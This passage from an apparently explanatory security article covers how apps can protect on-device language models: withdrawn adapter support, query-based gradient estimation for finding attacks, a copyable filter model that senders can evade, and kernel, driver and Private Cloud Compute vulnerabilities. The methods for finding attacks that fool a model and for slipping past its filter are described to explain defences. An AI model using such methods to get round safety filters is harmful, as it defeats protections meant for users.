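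An adapter also works with only one version of the main model. A developer reported on Apple Developer Forums in 2025 that a test version of macOS had rejected their adapter because it was trained for a different model from the one on the computer. After a model update, the app's developer has to train a new adapter, test it and deliver the right version to each phone. For an adversarially trained adapter, they would also need to generate new attacks.

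Apple has withdrawn the feature. In June 2026, a developer asked for a version 27 toolkit in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and the reply was that "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". An app that relied on an adapter for robustness would lose that protection when its user installed version 27.

Google has taken a similar course. In May 2024 it told developers that they could supply their own LoRA block for Gemini Nano. Its current guide no longer offers this and describes AICore as managing the blocks. Zhang and Couque give one argument for keeping adapter training within the company. When Google trains a block for a particular app, it includes safety examples so that the adaptation doesn't weaken the model's safety features. An outside developer might leave out these examples.

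Without adapters, an app could still search for attacks on the system model by sending it queries. For a picture, it could in principle estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and heᵢ changes only the i-th value of the picture, by h. The estimate takes two queries per value, so the three-input scam filter would need six queries and a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture would need 301,056. PGD would require a new estimate at every step. The app would also need a numerical loss, which it can't calculate from a label alone. Some attack methods use far fewer queries, and some work with labels alone.

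The lack of weights to train is a bigger obstacle for the app than finding attacks. The developer could rewrite the instructions to deal with the attacks, but this would rely on the model's existing abilities.

The developer could also put a small model in the app to filter messages before they reach the system model. The app could train this filter on the phone, using the attacks it had found. Suppose an attack fools the system model 76% of the time, and the filter catches four out of five attacked messages. If the two models fail independently, about 15% of the attacks get through. But a sender can copy the filter from the app and choose messages that it misses, which would bring the success rate back towards 76%.

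For more control, the developer can replace the system model with an open one run through Core AI, which works with the same Foundation Models framework. They could adversarially train that model before releasing the app, and could also look for a way to train adapters on the phone, as Geyko and colleagues did with a different runtime. Either way, anyone who installed the app could try to copy the model, and the developer would be responsible for repairing it.

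### Flaws beneath the model

Files and prompts from many apps pass through the same system software, some of which has more privileges than any app. An attacker who finds a programming error in that software may be able to exploit it without fooling a model.

Apple reported a buffer overflow in Vision, its framework for analysing images. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. A malicious file could crash an app that processed it (CVE-2026-20657). Apple fixed the error in iOS 26.4. In iOS 27, the language model can call Vision as a tool to read text and barcodes in pictures, so a tool call by the model can now pass a stranger's picture to this software.

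Errors in drivers can do more damage. A driver lets the operating system control a piece of hardware and often runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the system. In 2022 Apple fixed several flaws involving its Neural Engine, the part of its chips designed for machine learning, that could have let an app run code with kernel privileges. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* describes a flaw with the same effect in the software for the video encoder (CVE-2026-64747). An attacker who gains control of the kernel, even through a component that doesn't run language models, can potentially read other apps' data and any model weights in ordinary memory.

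In this respect, a model service may be safer than a runtime. An app that uses a runtime can supply its own model, which gives it considerable influence over the calculations that reach the driver. With a model service, the app controls the prompt, but Apple or Google controls the model. AICore also can't connect to the internet directly, which could limit the damage if an attacker took it over. Neither protection would help much against an attacker who already controlled the kernel.

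Requests to Private Cloud Compute depend on the security of Apple's servers. Apple designed them to keep no user data after answering a request and to release only approved records of their operation. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the server runs only software Apple has published.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes a flaw that the company's researcher found in that software (CVE-2026-20685). An attacker who controlled a server's setup instructions could exploit the program that prepares the server at startup, and write files to the server with root privileges. The researcher used this to redirect records of the server's operation to a computer outside Apple's protected system. One check that might have prevented the attack was an empty function, and another was optional. The researcher received a $150,000 award.

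The work used Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which lets outsiders run a genuine copy of the server software in a virtual machine. To attack the live service, someone would also have to influence how Apple sets up its servers. An app or the sender of a scam message can't normally do that, but a malicious insider or someone who had already broken into Apple's systems might.

The phone's check wouldn't necessarily have protected users, because the vulnerable program was part of the software that Apple had published. The check verifies which software a server is running, not whether that software has errors. Publishing the software did make this error easier to find, since outside researchers could read and test the code. They usually can't do that with the servers behind an ordinary AI service.
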